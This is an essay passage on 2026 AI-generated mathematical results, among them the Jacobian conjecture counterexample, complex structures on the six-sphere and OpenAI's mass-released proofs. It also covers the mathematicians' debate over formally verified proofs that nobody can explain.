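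A function can be invertible near every point without being invertible overall. The derivative of the exponential function is never zero, for example, but the function equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its present form in 1939, was that this cannot happen with polynomial maps. If a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, the map should have a polynomial inverse. The map (x + y², y), for instance, has determinant 1 and inverse (x − y², y).

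According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. On July 19, 2026, Alpöge wrote on X that it was false and gave this map:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\[2pt] y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\[2pt] 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

### Checking it by hand

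Two inputs with the same output are enough to rule out an inverse. Here there are three:

$$F\left(0,0,-\tfrac14\right)=F\left(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2\right)=F\left(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}2\right)=\left(-\tfrac14,0,0\right).$$

The first takes no work, because almost every term vanishes when x and y are zero. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the three components are

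$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}8-\tfrac{27}8=0,\qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}2=0.$$

The third point then follows, because reversing the signs of x and y doesn't change the first component and only reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero.

The determinant is the longer half of the check. Any computer algebra system returns −2 immediately, but a change of variables makes the calculation short enough for paper. Call the three outputs P, Q and R. For x ≠ 0, let v = 1/x and w = y + 1/x. Then

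$$P=vw+w^2-Rw^3,\qquad Q=2v+4w-3Rw^2.$$

The map from (x, y, z) to (w, v, R) has determinant −x, and the map from (w, v, R) to (P, Q, R) has determinant 2v. The determinant of the whole map is their product, −2xv = −2. Since this determinant is a polynomial, it is also −2 where x = 0.

The same variables show where the three inputs come from. Eliminating v gives a cubic equation for w,

$$Rw^3-2w^2+Qw-2P=0,$$

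and 2v turns out to be the derivative of the left side. So each root w with a nonzero derivative gives one input for the output (P, Q, R), and a typical cubic has three such roots. If two roots move together, the derivative there tends to zero, v does too, and x = 1/v runs off to infinity. The two inputs escape before they can meet. If they met at an ordinary point, the map would fold there and the determinant would be zero.

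The counterexample also settles every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension, because a polynomial with constant nonzero derivative has the form ax + b. The two-variable case is still open.

### From "how" to "why" in a few days

Machine checks appeared almost at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated July 20, verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant comparable to Lean.

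Some mathematicians wanted more than a correct formula. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that a result like this gives the "how" without the "why". In Smithsonian Magazine, Andrew Blumberg of Columbia compared it to a stone tablet announcing that cancer can be cured, to make the point that people want to learn something from an answer.

According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang addressed this complaint one day after the counterexample by posting a geometric explanation, which he had also used AI to find. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on Terence Tao's blog What's new, restates the explanation in terms of multiplying polynomials. A product of three different linear factors can be split into one linear and one quadratic factor in three ways, so multiplication is three-to-one. But if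 the linear and quadratic factors share no root, they remain distinguishable after a small change to the product, and multiplication stays invertible nearby. Tao then fixes one coefficient of the product, which reduces the number of dimensions to three. The allowed factor pairs form an ordinary three-dimensional complex space with polynomial coordinates. Tao checks this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

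Others generalized the example. Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) constructs maps in every dimension above two for which the typical output comes from as many inputs as one likes, including an explicit five-dimensional map for which it comes from twelve.

### Who found the map?

In his post, Alpöge thanked Mathew for asking about the conjecture and "my other close friend fable for working during the world cup final". Taken at face value, this means Mathew raised the question and Fable 5 found the map.

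Some commentators say instead that Alpöge steered Fable 5 toward promising kinds of polynomial, had it test far more candidates than a person could, and recognized the right one. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* takes a similar view in its title. The evidence for this is mostly his background. He has a Princeton doctorate and works on number theory and arithmetic geometry, so he could certainly have given useful directions, but the commentators don't show a prompt or transcript in which he does.

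Testing candidates would also have been a poor way to find this map. By Tao's count, a general map of degree seven has to satisfy about 1,300 equations to make its determinant constant, while each of its three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Either Fable 5 or Alpöge must have had a structural idea, though not necessarily a deep one. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts with x + x²y, tries x + x²y + x³z as the third component of a counterexample, and arrives at essentially Alpöge's map. This route is short in hindsight, and a good mathematician could have suggested something like it in a prompt.

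The claim that the model found the map has better support, since the only person who was there credited the model. But that credit is one joking sentence from an employee of the company that sells the model. Papailiopoulos's footnote is also one person's account, though he lists what he did and what the models did.

### A complex structure on the six-sphere

Alpöge's second result answers Heinz Hopf's 1947 question of whether the six-sphere has a complex structure. The six-sphere, S⁶, is the set of points at distance one from the origin in seven-dimensional space. A complex structure on S⁶ is a way to cover it with patches and label each point in a patch with three complex numbers, so that converting between the labels of overlapping patches is always complex-differentiable. The ordinary sphere has a complex structure with two patches. One leaves out the north pole and labels each point with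 a complex number z, and the other leaves out the south pole and uses 1/z.

Hopf proved that the four- and eight-dimensional spheres have no complex structure, and by the early 1950s Borel and Serre had ruled out every sphere except the ordinary sphere S² and S⁶. Mathematicians later argued both that S⁶ has a complex structure and that it doesn't, but Engel (2026) reports in *Complex structures on $S^6$* that none of these arguments held up.

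On August 23, 2026, Alpöge announced that S⁶ has a complex structure. Bischoff and Howlett report in *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres* that he used an internal version of Claude. Engel lists the manuscript's authors as Claude and Alpöge, in that order, and notes that nobody has documented how the two interacted.

The proof constructs a space with three complex dimensions and shows that it is S⁶ in disguise. In Engel's version the construction goes roughly as follows:

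1. Start with a family of elliptic curves, which are doughnut-shaped surfaces, one for each point of an ordinary sphere. Three of them are degenerate.
2. Attach a copy of the nonzero complex numbers to every point of every curve. This adds the third dimension.
3. Identify each point with the one reached by a fixed shift along its curve together with a shrinking of the new coordinate. The new direction then closes up, and every ordinary curve has become a torus of two complex dimensions.
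4. Fill in the torus family at one of the three degenerate places. At the other two, insert special fibers that the neighboring tori wrap around three and four times.

The last step determines the topology. Afterwards every loop in the space is a combination of two: c, which runs inside a torus, and x, which goes around one of the special fibers. They commute and satisfy

$$x^3=c^m,\qquad x^{-4}=c^n,$$

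where m and n are whole numbers that depend on how one inserts the fibers. With m = 1 and n = −1, both x³ and x⁴ equal c. Then x is trivial, c is too, and every loop can shrink to a point, as on a sphere. With m = n = 1 there would be seven different classes of loop, and the space could not be S⁶.

A longer calculation shows that the space also has no holes of any intermediate dimension. Two theorems from the 1960s then complete the proof. Smale's theorem implies that the space is topologically a six-sphere, and Kervaire and Milnor's shows that a six-sphere has only one smooth structure, so the space must have the standard one.

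### Why experts had trouble with the text

Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Kakaes for the Quanta column *Transformation* that the manuscript was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed and took the blame, saying he had been too excited to take time to explain the result clearly.

Bischoff and Howlett call the document "nigh-indecipherable" and say that proofs by language models often give too much space to minor details and too little to important steps. Engel's more specific criticism is that the text obscures the geometry. Its central object is a period matrix, whose four columns, (6μ, β), (τ, μ), (1, 0) and (0, 1), generate the grid of points that defines each torus. The entries μ, τ and β are functions whose values vary from one torus to the next. The matrix describes the tori adequately but doesn't show where μ and β come from. In Engel's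 version, τ describes the elliptic curve, μ comes from the attached copies of the nonzero complex numbers, and β comes from the identification in the third step.

The new complex structure also contradicted a published theorem. It comes with a map onto the ordinary sphere, and in 1998 Campana, Demailly and Peternell had published a proof that no complex structure on S⁶ could have one. (Kakaes describes their paper as ruling out every complex structure, which is more than they claimed.) In a 2019 corrigendum, *The algebraic dimension of compact complex threefolds with vanishing second Betti number*, the three wrote that a lemma behind their main result was incorrect in general, and they tried to repair the consequences. Liu and Rollenske (2026) write in *Yet Another Family of Complex Structures on $S^6$* that only a few experts understood that this left room for a structure of the kind Claude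 constructed. They themselves heard about it only after Alpöge's announcement.

A specialist who opened the 108-page manuscript in August therefore had good reason to suspect an error, and the writing made it hard to check for one.

### Engel's rewrite and the formal proof

Philip Engel, of the University of Illinois Chicago, posted an explanation on August 27, four days after the announcement. The October version proves the theorem in full in about 25 pages. He used ChatGPT to explore the original and draft arguments, then verified the mathematics independently. He replaced the original's approach with the geometric one and left out some material unnecessary for the theorem, including a detailed discussion of the 1998 paper.

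Around the same time, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI formalized the result in Lean. The description of his repository, *HopfProblem*, states the result as the existence of a complex structure compatible with the standard topology of S⁶, without mentioning the smooth structure, which is part of Engel's theorem. The difference is unimportant here because Kervaire and Milnor's theorem covers it, but a reader has to know that theorem to see why.

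Abouzaid told Kakaes that the formal proof was making mathematicians confident in the statement, but that the work of understanding Alpöge's argument had "just begun". So for some weeks, people had good reason to believe the theorem but little idea why it was true.

Specialists accepted the result in stages. *Conditional Oka Complex Structures of the Six-Sphere* (2026), from September, states its results about S⁶ on the assumption that Alpöge had identified the space correctly. Late that month, Bischoff and Howlett called the result unverified, but they also reported the Lean proof and quoted Robert Bryant of Duke University on an "emerging consensus" that the construction was plausible. By October, specialists were building on it as an established theorem. In *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere*, Viaclovsky (2026) modifies the original example to get infinitely many new complex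 structures on S⁶, with no upper limit on the number of independent ways to deform them.

There are other new families. *A two-parameter family of complex structures on $S^6$* (2026) starts from a different family of elliptic curves, and Liu and Rollenske found another while trying to understand the first. They mention that a computer search by Engel found at least seventeen more. With so many additional families, it would be very surprising if the original theorem were false.

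### Who does the explaining

Alpöge's counterexample needed almost no exposition, because readers can check it by evaluating three points and one determinant, regardless of how he or Fable 5 found it. The explanations that followed were valuable, but readers didn't need them to believe the result.

Neither the S⁶ theorem nor the MIMO theorem has a shortcut of this kind. Each needs a long argument that somebody has to make readable. Papailiopoulos also started with a proof he could not read, and he spent most of a week having the models simplify it before he posted anything. Alpöge posted his proof before simplifying it, so that work fell to his readers.

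This takes more time in total if many readers do the same work separately. A week of an author's time is well spent if it saves twenty readers two days each. Before August 27, anyone who wanted to follow the S⁶ proof had to decode the period matrix alone, and someone who gave up after three days had no usable result.

But releasing the manuscript early had advantages. Engel knew this kind of geometry well and probably explained it better than Alpöge, a number theorist, would have after another week. Liu and Rollenske's effort to understand the construction led them to a new one. All of this would have started later if Alpöge had held the manuscript back until it was readable.

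It worked because the problem, a 79-year-old question about spheres, was famous enough to attract volunteers, including some of the few people able to rewrite the answer. Papailiopoulos could not have counted on such help. His theorem lowers a proven threshold from 4 log N to 2 log N in a model without error-correcting codes, and a dense proof on that subject might well have gone unread. Alexeev's Lean proof verified the S⁶ theorem within days, but Papailiopoulos had no formal proof of his theorem, so he had to understand the argument himself before he could vouch for it.

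Later authors have mostly relied on the readable version. Liu and Rollenske write that their proof follows Engel's approach very closely, and they list six other recent preprints that do the same. They stress that they aimed for human readability throughout, "in contrast to some recent contributions", so some of the follow-up papers are apparently hard to read, as the original was.

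## OpenAI's ten proofs of August 2026 and the larger releases that followed

On August 1, 2026, three weeks before Alpöge announced the S⁶ theorem, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. They came from an internal version of Astra, a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics, and mathematicians were arguing about how much a correct proof matters if nobody can explain it.

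### The ten results

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the company tests its models on open research problems during development. It presents ten of the results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Tighter upper limits on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space |
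| Binary and spherical codes | Exponentially better limits on the size of a code whose codewords must be a given distance apart |
| Non-sofic groups | A group that finite permutations cannot approximate |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | False: certain groups are not determined by the operator algebras built from them |
| Arithmetic circuits | A formula for the permanent of an n × n matrix needs a size of at least order n⁴/log n |
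| Quantum parallel repetition | The chance of winning every copy of a repeated game falls exponentially |
| Closest vector problem | Even an approximate solution is hard to find in the worst case |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The largest volume of a convex body whose center of mass is its only interior lattice point |
| Multicolor Ramsey numbers | With k colors, a network can grow faster than exponentially in k before a one-colored triangle is unavoidable |
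| Extremal number conjectures | Answers to two of Erdős's problems about networks that avoid given patterns |

A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of some fixed columns, and the closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target. ML detection in MIMO is the same task with only +1 and −1 allowed as coefficients. OpenAI's theorem, like Verdú's, concerns the worst possible columns, so it doesn't conflict with Papailiopoulos's MIMO theorem, which concerns random ones.

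### The cost and what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI writes that the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions would cost "roughly $2,000" at the API prices for Sol. This could mean $2,000 for all ten or for each. Willison (2026) took it to mean less than $2,000 each, which would put the total under $20,000. The figure excludes the work that came after the solutions, as well as the failures. Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

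After the model found the arguments, people at OpenAI used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript has 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no unproved steps. OpenAI credits the mathematical arguments to its system and takes responsibility for their correctness, much as Papailiopoulos does in his footnote.

OpenAI also released a document for each solution in which the model describes its thinking. According to Willison, the model reconstructed these accounts from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. An account written afterwards can easily omit dead ends and make a lucky guess look planned, so these documents are weaker evidence than the traces themselves. Willison called the release fairly transparent overall but wanted to see the prompts, which OpenAI also withheld. Without them, outsiders could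 not tell whether somebody had given the model a useful hint.

### Quantum parallel repetition

The result on quantum parallel repetition is about games in which two cooperating players, Alice and Bob, each answer a question from a referee. The referee chooses the two questions at random from a distribution both players know, and a fixed rule decides whether the players win. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot talk during the game. In the quantum version, they can also share entangled particles. The value of the game is their highest possible probability of winning.

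Now suppose the referee plays n copies of the game at once. Each player sees all n questions before answering any of them, and the players win only if they win every copy. If one copy has value v, the players would win with probability vⁿ by playing the copies separately. They can sometimes do better by using all n questions to choose each answer.

Uriel Feige found an example. Alice and Bob each receive a random bit. To win, both must name the same player and the bit that player received. Without entanglement, they can win at most half the time, for instance by always naming Alice and having Bob guess her bit. They can also win both of two copies half the time, rather than the quarter one would expect. Call Alice's bits x₁ and x₂ and Bob's y₁ and y₂. In the first copy both name Alice, and in the second both name Bob. Alice gives x₁ as the bit both times, and Bob gives y₂ both times. They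 win both copies whenever x₁ = y₂, which happens half the time.

So repetition may not help the referee at first. Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that it does in the long run, for players without entanglement. Unless they can win a single copy with certainty, their chance of winning all n falls exponentially. To see how such a proof works, let W_i be the event that they win copy i, so that

$$\Pr\{\text{win all}\}=\Pr\{W_1\}\,\Pr\{W_2\mid W_1\}\cdots\Pr\{W_n\mid W_1,\dots,W_{n-1}\}.$$

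If a fixed fraction of these factors stay below some number less than one, the product falls exponentially. After winning some of the copies, the players can't be nearly certain to win another one, because they could then win the single game more often than its value allows. They would pretend they had already won those copies of the repeated game and put their real questions into the copy they expect to win.

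The argument requires Alice and Bob to pretend convincingly without talking. Players without entanglement need matching random data to do this. Entangled players need a shared quantum state that depends on both questions, but each player knows only one of them.

Henry Yuen worked on this problem for a couple of years as a graduate student. In 2016 he proved that the winning chance falls at least polynomially in n, but whether it falls exponentially remained open. An exponential bound would be much stronger. For example, 0.9ⁿ reaches 1% at n = 44, while n^(−1/4) reaches it only at n = 100 million.

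OpenAI's proof shows that it is, for general two-player games. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that the proof starts where his paper left off and overcomes the limits of his strategy with techniques that operator theorists and functional analysts probably know collectively. The central step aligns the players' states using Uhlmann's theorem: if two pure states of a joint system look the same from Bob's side, Alice can turn one into the other by acting only on her own part. The difficulty is choosing the states. The model's choice uses a resolvent, a matrix inverse of the form (M + tI)⁻¹. (Up to a constant factor, the matrix B in the MIMO proof is also a resolvent.) Calculations with matrix entropy show that the choice works.

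### A proof its best reader did not understand

Few people were better placed than Yuen to read this proof. He had always meant to return to the problem, and about a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on it but hadn't made much progress. Lijie Chen had sent him a writeup a few days before the announcement, but he hadn't looked at it yet. He posted his reaction on August 2, one day after the release, so it was a first impression.

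He presumed the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. Even then, he would not know why anyone would have tried this approach, whether some wider theory makes it the obvious thing to do, or what else the technique can prove. He spent an hour asking ChatGPT about this and found its answers frustrating. The model's narration was no more helpful on this point, since it goes straight from the problem statement to the resolvent.

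Yuen was also disappointed with the manuscript, which spends pages on routine setup and introduces the crucial transformation in Section 4 as if it were nothing special. He writes that a paper like that normally makes him suspect its authors are hiding something. The Lean proof gave him a reason to trust this result anyway, but it "doesn't give me any understanding". He wished OpenAI had used a couple more prompts to clean up the text.

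He was nonetheless in awe of the results and hoped to learn the answers to other problems he had thought about for years. He also wondered what he would do once AI had answered all of them.

### From ten results to hundreds

The sphere-packing result is the closest of the ten to wireless communication, and Murtagh explains it for general readers in *OpenAI cracks the hidden math that keeps your texts from turning to gibberish*. Without overlapping, equal circles can cover at most about 90.7% of the plane, and equal balls can fill at most about 74% of ordinary space. In most higher dimensions nobody knows the best packing, so mathematicians prove upper limits on its density instead. Astra's new limits broke a barrier that had stood for 48 years.

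Packing is relevant to phones because each permitted message can be represented as a point, surrounded by a ball that contains the signals noise is likely to turn it into. If the balls don't overlap, the receiver can tell the messages apart. A limit on packing therefore limits codes, the part of a radio link that the MIMO theorem doesn't cover.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the solution shows that a smooth flow can sometimes "blow up", or develop infinite values in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who had been working on the equations together, clashed with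 OpenAI over credit for the result, according to Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of them and proved special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples and most of the rest are general proofs, so the model did much more than search for counterexamples.

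Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much, the whole run cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per success. Willison had noted in August that this kind of figure was missing.

Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, counts about 300 verified proofs, but he may have counted papers rather than results, since 42% of the 722 papers is 303. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". One of the papers he lists gives a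 method for multiplying N × N matrices in roughly N^(9/4) operations. In theory, this would also speed up the linear solve in the MIMO detector, which takes N³ operations by the usual method.

| Result | Date in 2026 | System | Human role | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing | August 1 | Internal version of Astra | Prepared the manuscript with the model | Lean |
| October release | October 6 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Gave the model about 4,000 problems | Lean for 42% of the results |
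| Local smoothing | Proved October 18, released about a week later | OpenAI model | Outside experts advised on the release | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | Claude | Alpöge guided the search | Lean, with endorsements from two Lean organizations |
| Exotic four-spheres | December 4 | Internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians had earlier developed one of the two methods | Lean for the existence of an example |

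### Local smoothing and the exponential time hypothesis

A wave can focus extremely strongly at one instant. In 1991, Christopher Sogge conjectured that such focusing cannot last, so it is much milder at a typical moment. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case of this local smoothing conjecture in 2019, and OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture.

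*OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet DoNews, reports that the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. It then asked outside experts how to involve the mathematical community, and on their advice it published what the model had written.

OpenAI handled another result from the same announcement differently. Its system had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that solving certain logic puzzles takes time exponential in their size. Lean checked this proof too, and OpenAI invited three specialists to lead the work of studying and explaining it. Two of them, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped propose the hypothesis.

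### The Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeros of the zeta function, and it limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Write π(x) for the number of primes up to x and Li(x) for a standard smooth estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|\le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

for some constant C and all x ≥ 2. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it.

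He described his own part in more detail this time. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But Maier points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there is no paper. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

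The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, which expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. On November 25, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) still described the proof as lacking a complete human explanation.

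Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about as long, but mathematicians already had a proof of that theorem to study. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had only the code and Alpöge's note.

### The exotic spheres and the gap between paper and code

Six OpenAI papers dated December 4 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are no exotic four-spheres. An exotic four-sphere is a space that can be stretched continuously, but not smoothly, into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere.

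杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, reports that the six papers have about 465 pages and take two routes. One uses Khovanov homology, which assigns algebraic data to knots and links. The other counts nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions to equations from gauge theory. The Lean proof takes the monopole route to show that a counterexample exists. Lean has not checked the papers' further claims, such as that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres.

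Kim Morrison, who now works with Lean, had helped develop the theory behind the other route while still a research mathematician. The theory concerns surfaces in a four-dimensional space with some balls removed. Each surface meets the boundary of a ball in a link, and each ball is labeled with a Khovanov homology class of that link. The resulting objects are called "lasagna modules". In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison is excited but jokes that without a Lean proof the lasagna argument may be nonsense, since "That's how late 2026 mathematics works". Morrison opened a repository with a plan for formalizing the argument and invited readers to have their own AIs work on the gaps. So the argument Morrison knew best had been written up in a paper but not formally checked, and the existing formal check covered a different argument.

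### Correct proofs that nobody can explain

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist at UCLA, had described the problem before most of these results existed. In his August essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving. "Solve as many problems as possible" is too weak, because every mathematician with a public email address receives false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So he adds that the proofs must be verified. But it's possible that no human understands a verified proof well enough to explain it, so he also requires that mathematicians be able to understand and communicate the result. By November the Riemann hypothesis itself had become an example of the difficulty of understanding and explaining verified proofs.

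The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that Tao warned in an August talk of 100,000-line proofs that even the people who wrote the prompts might not understand. The Riemann proof is about 170 times that length.

On September 3, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem generated mainly by AI might "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. He argued that a solution would not change weather forecasts, because engineers already know how well their fluid simulations work. He valued the problem for the ideas that people would develop while solving it. Brumfiel's report two weeks after the announcement supports him so far, since mathematicians said they weren't learning much from the solution. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted on September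 9, Tao also feared that mathematicians would now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions.

On September 11, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists published a declaration, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that mass-produced answers will disrupt this process, and they criticize companies for announcing results without a proper writeup or citations of earlier work. But they also write that AI could enhance genuine mathematical study. A month later, in *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), Tao criticized the "excessive emphasis" on automated problem solving and proposed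 using AI to support the mathematical community instead.

*Tao's Rule of Thumb (which applies very well to software)*, an online discussion, quotes a good objection to all this from Tao, who thinks people should regard a proof as incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even after formal verification. One commenter replied with the example of chess, where players accept an engine's evaluation of a position without being able to say why it is right. The same commenter thought unexplained counterexamples were fine because they stop people from wasting time.

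The exponential time hypothesis is a strong case for the objection. Hundreds of papers had assumed it to show that various problems are hard, and its refutation removes that support whether or not anyone understands the proof. Likewise, many theorems that mathematicians proved by assuming the Riemann hypothesis no longer need that assumption. But an unexplained answer to a problem like Navier–Stokes is worth much less if Tao is right that the problem's main value lay in the methods.

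Some mathematicians welcomed the results but disliked how they were presented. *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (Calegari, 2026) calls the October release a watershed with "some tremendous ideas", but says the papers are "atrociously written" and some of them are wrong. Calegari thinks mathematicians should put their effort into what they control, such as hiring, publishing and training students. He also doubts that solving problems will exhaust a subject. He argues that solving every problem in the Langlands program, a large part of modern number theory, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry.

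Avigad (2026) found in *The Future of Mathematics* that the tone of the community's responses was generally positive. Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should receive the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn. Under such a system, Engel's rewrite of the S⁶ proof might count as much as the original.

Amit Sahai, who co-wrote the unclonable encryption proof, thinks many more people will be needed to understand ideas from AI. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), he imagines research groups that each spend a term or a year on one set of these ideas. His example is a fusion power plant designed by AI. A proof that it is safe would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so somebody has to judge whether the real plant fits the model. The MIMO theorem has the same limit, since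 its guarantee holds for independent Gaussian channel entries that the receiver knows exactly.

The question was still open at a panel discussion at MIT on November 16, described in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026). Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years. Buckmaster had earlier called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement quoted in *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). At the panel, he told the audience, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." By then, according to a headline in Kakaes's column, mathematicians were racing to simplify AI proofs.

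### The MIMO proof by comparison

Papailiopoulos used publicly available models and worked for neither of the companies that made them. He had no Lean proof, and he did not announce the theorem until he could follow every step. In August, OpenAI had a formal check for every result but also a manuscript that left Yuen puzzled. By Tao's rule, the MIMO proof was more complete when announced than OpenAI's proofs were, although it was also more likely to contain an undetected error.

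The condition especially suited his problem. Physicists had already predicted the threshold of 2 log N, so an unexplained certificate would mostly have confirmed what they believed. It would also have left readers unable to work out how enormous N has to be, because that requires reading the lemmas.

The same condition would be hard to apply to a release as large as October's. One person spending a week on each result would need about seven years to work through 372 results, and nobody knows all the fields involved. But in the MIMO case, the models did most of the rewriting, while Papailiopoulos kept telling them that he still couldn't follow. OpenAI could have asked Yuen to take that role for the parallel repetition proof before August 1.
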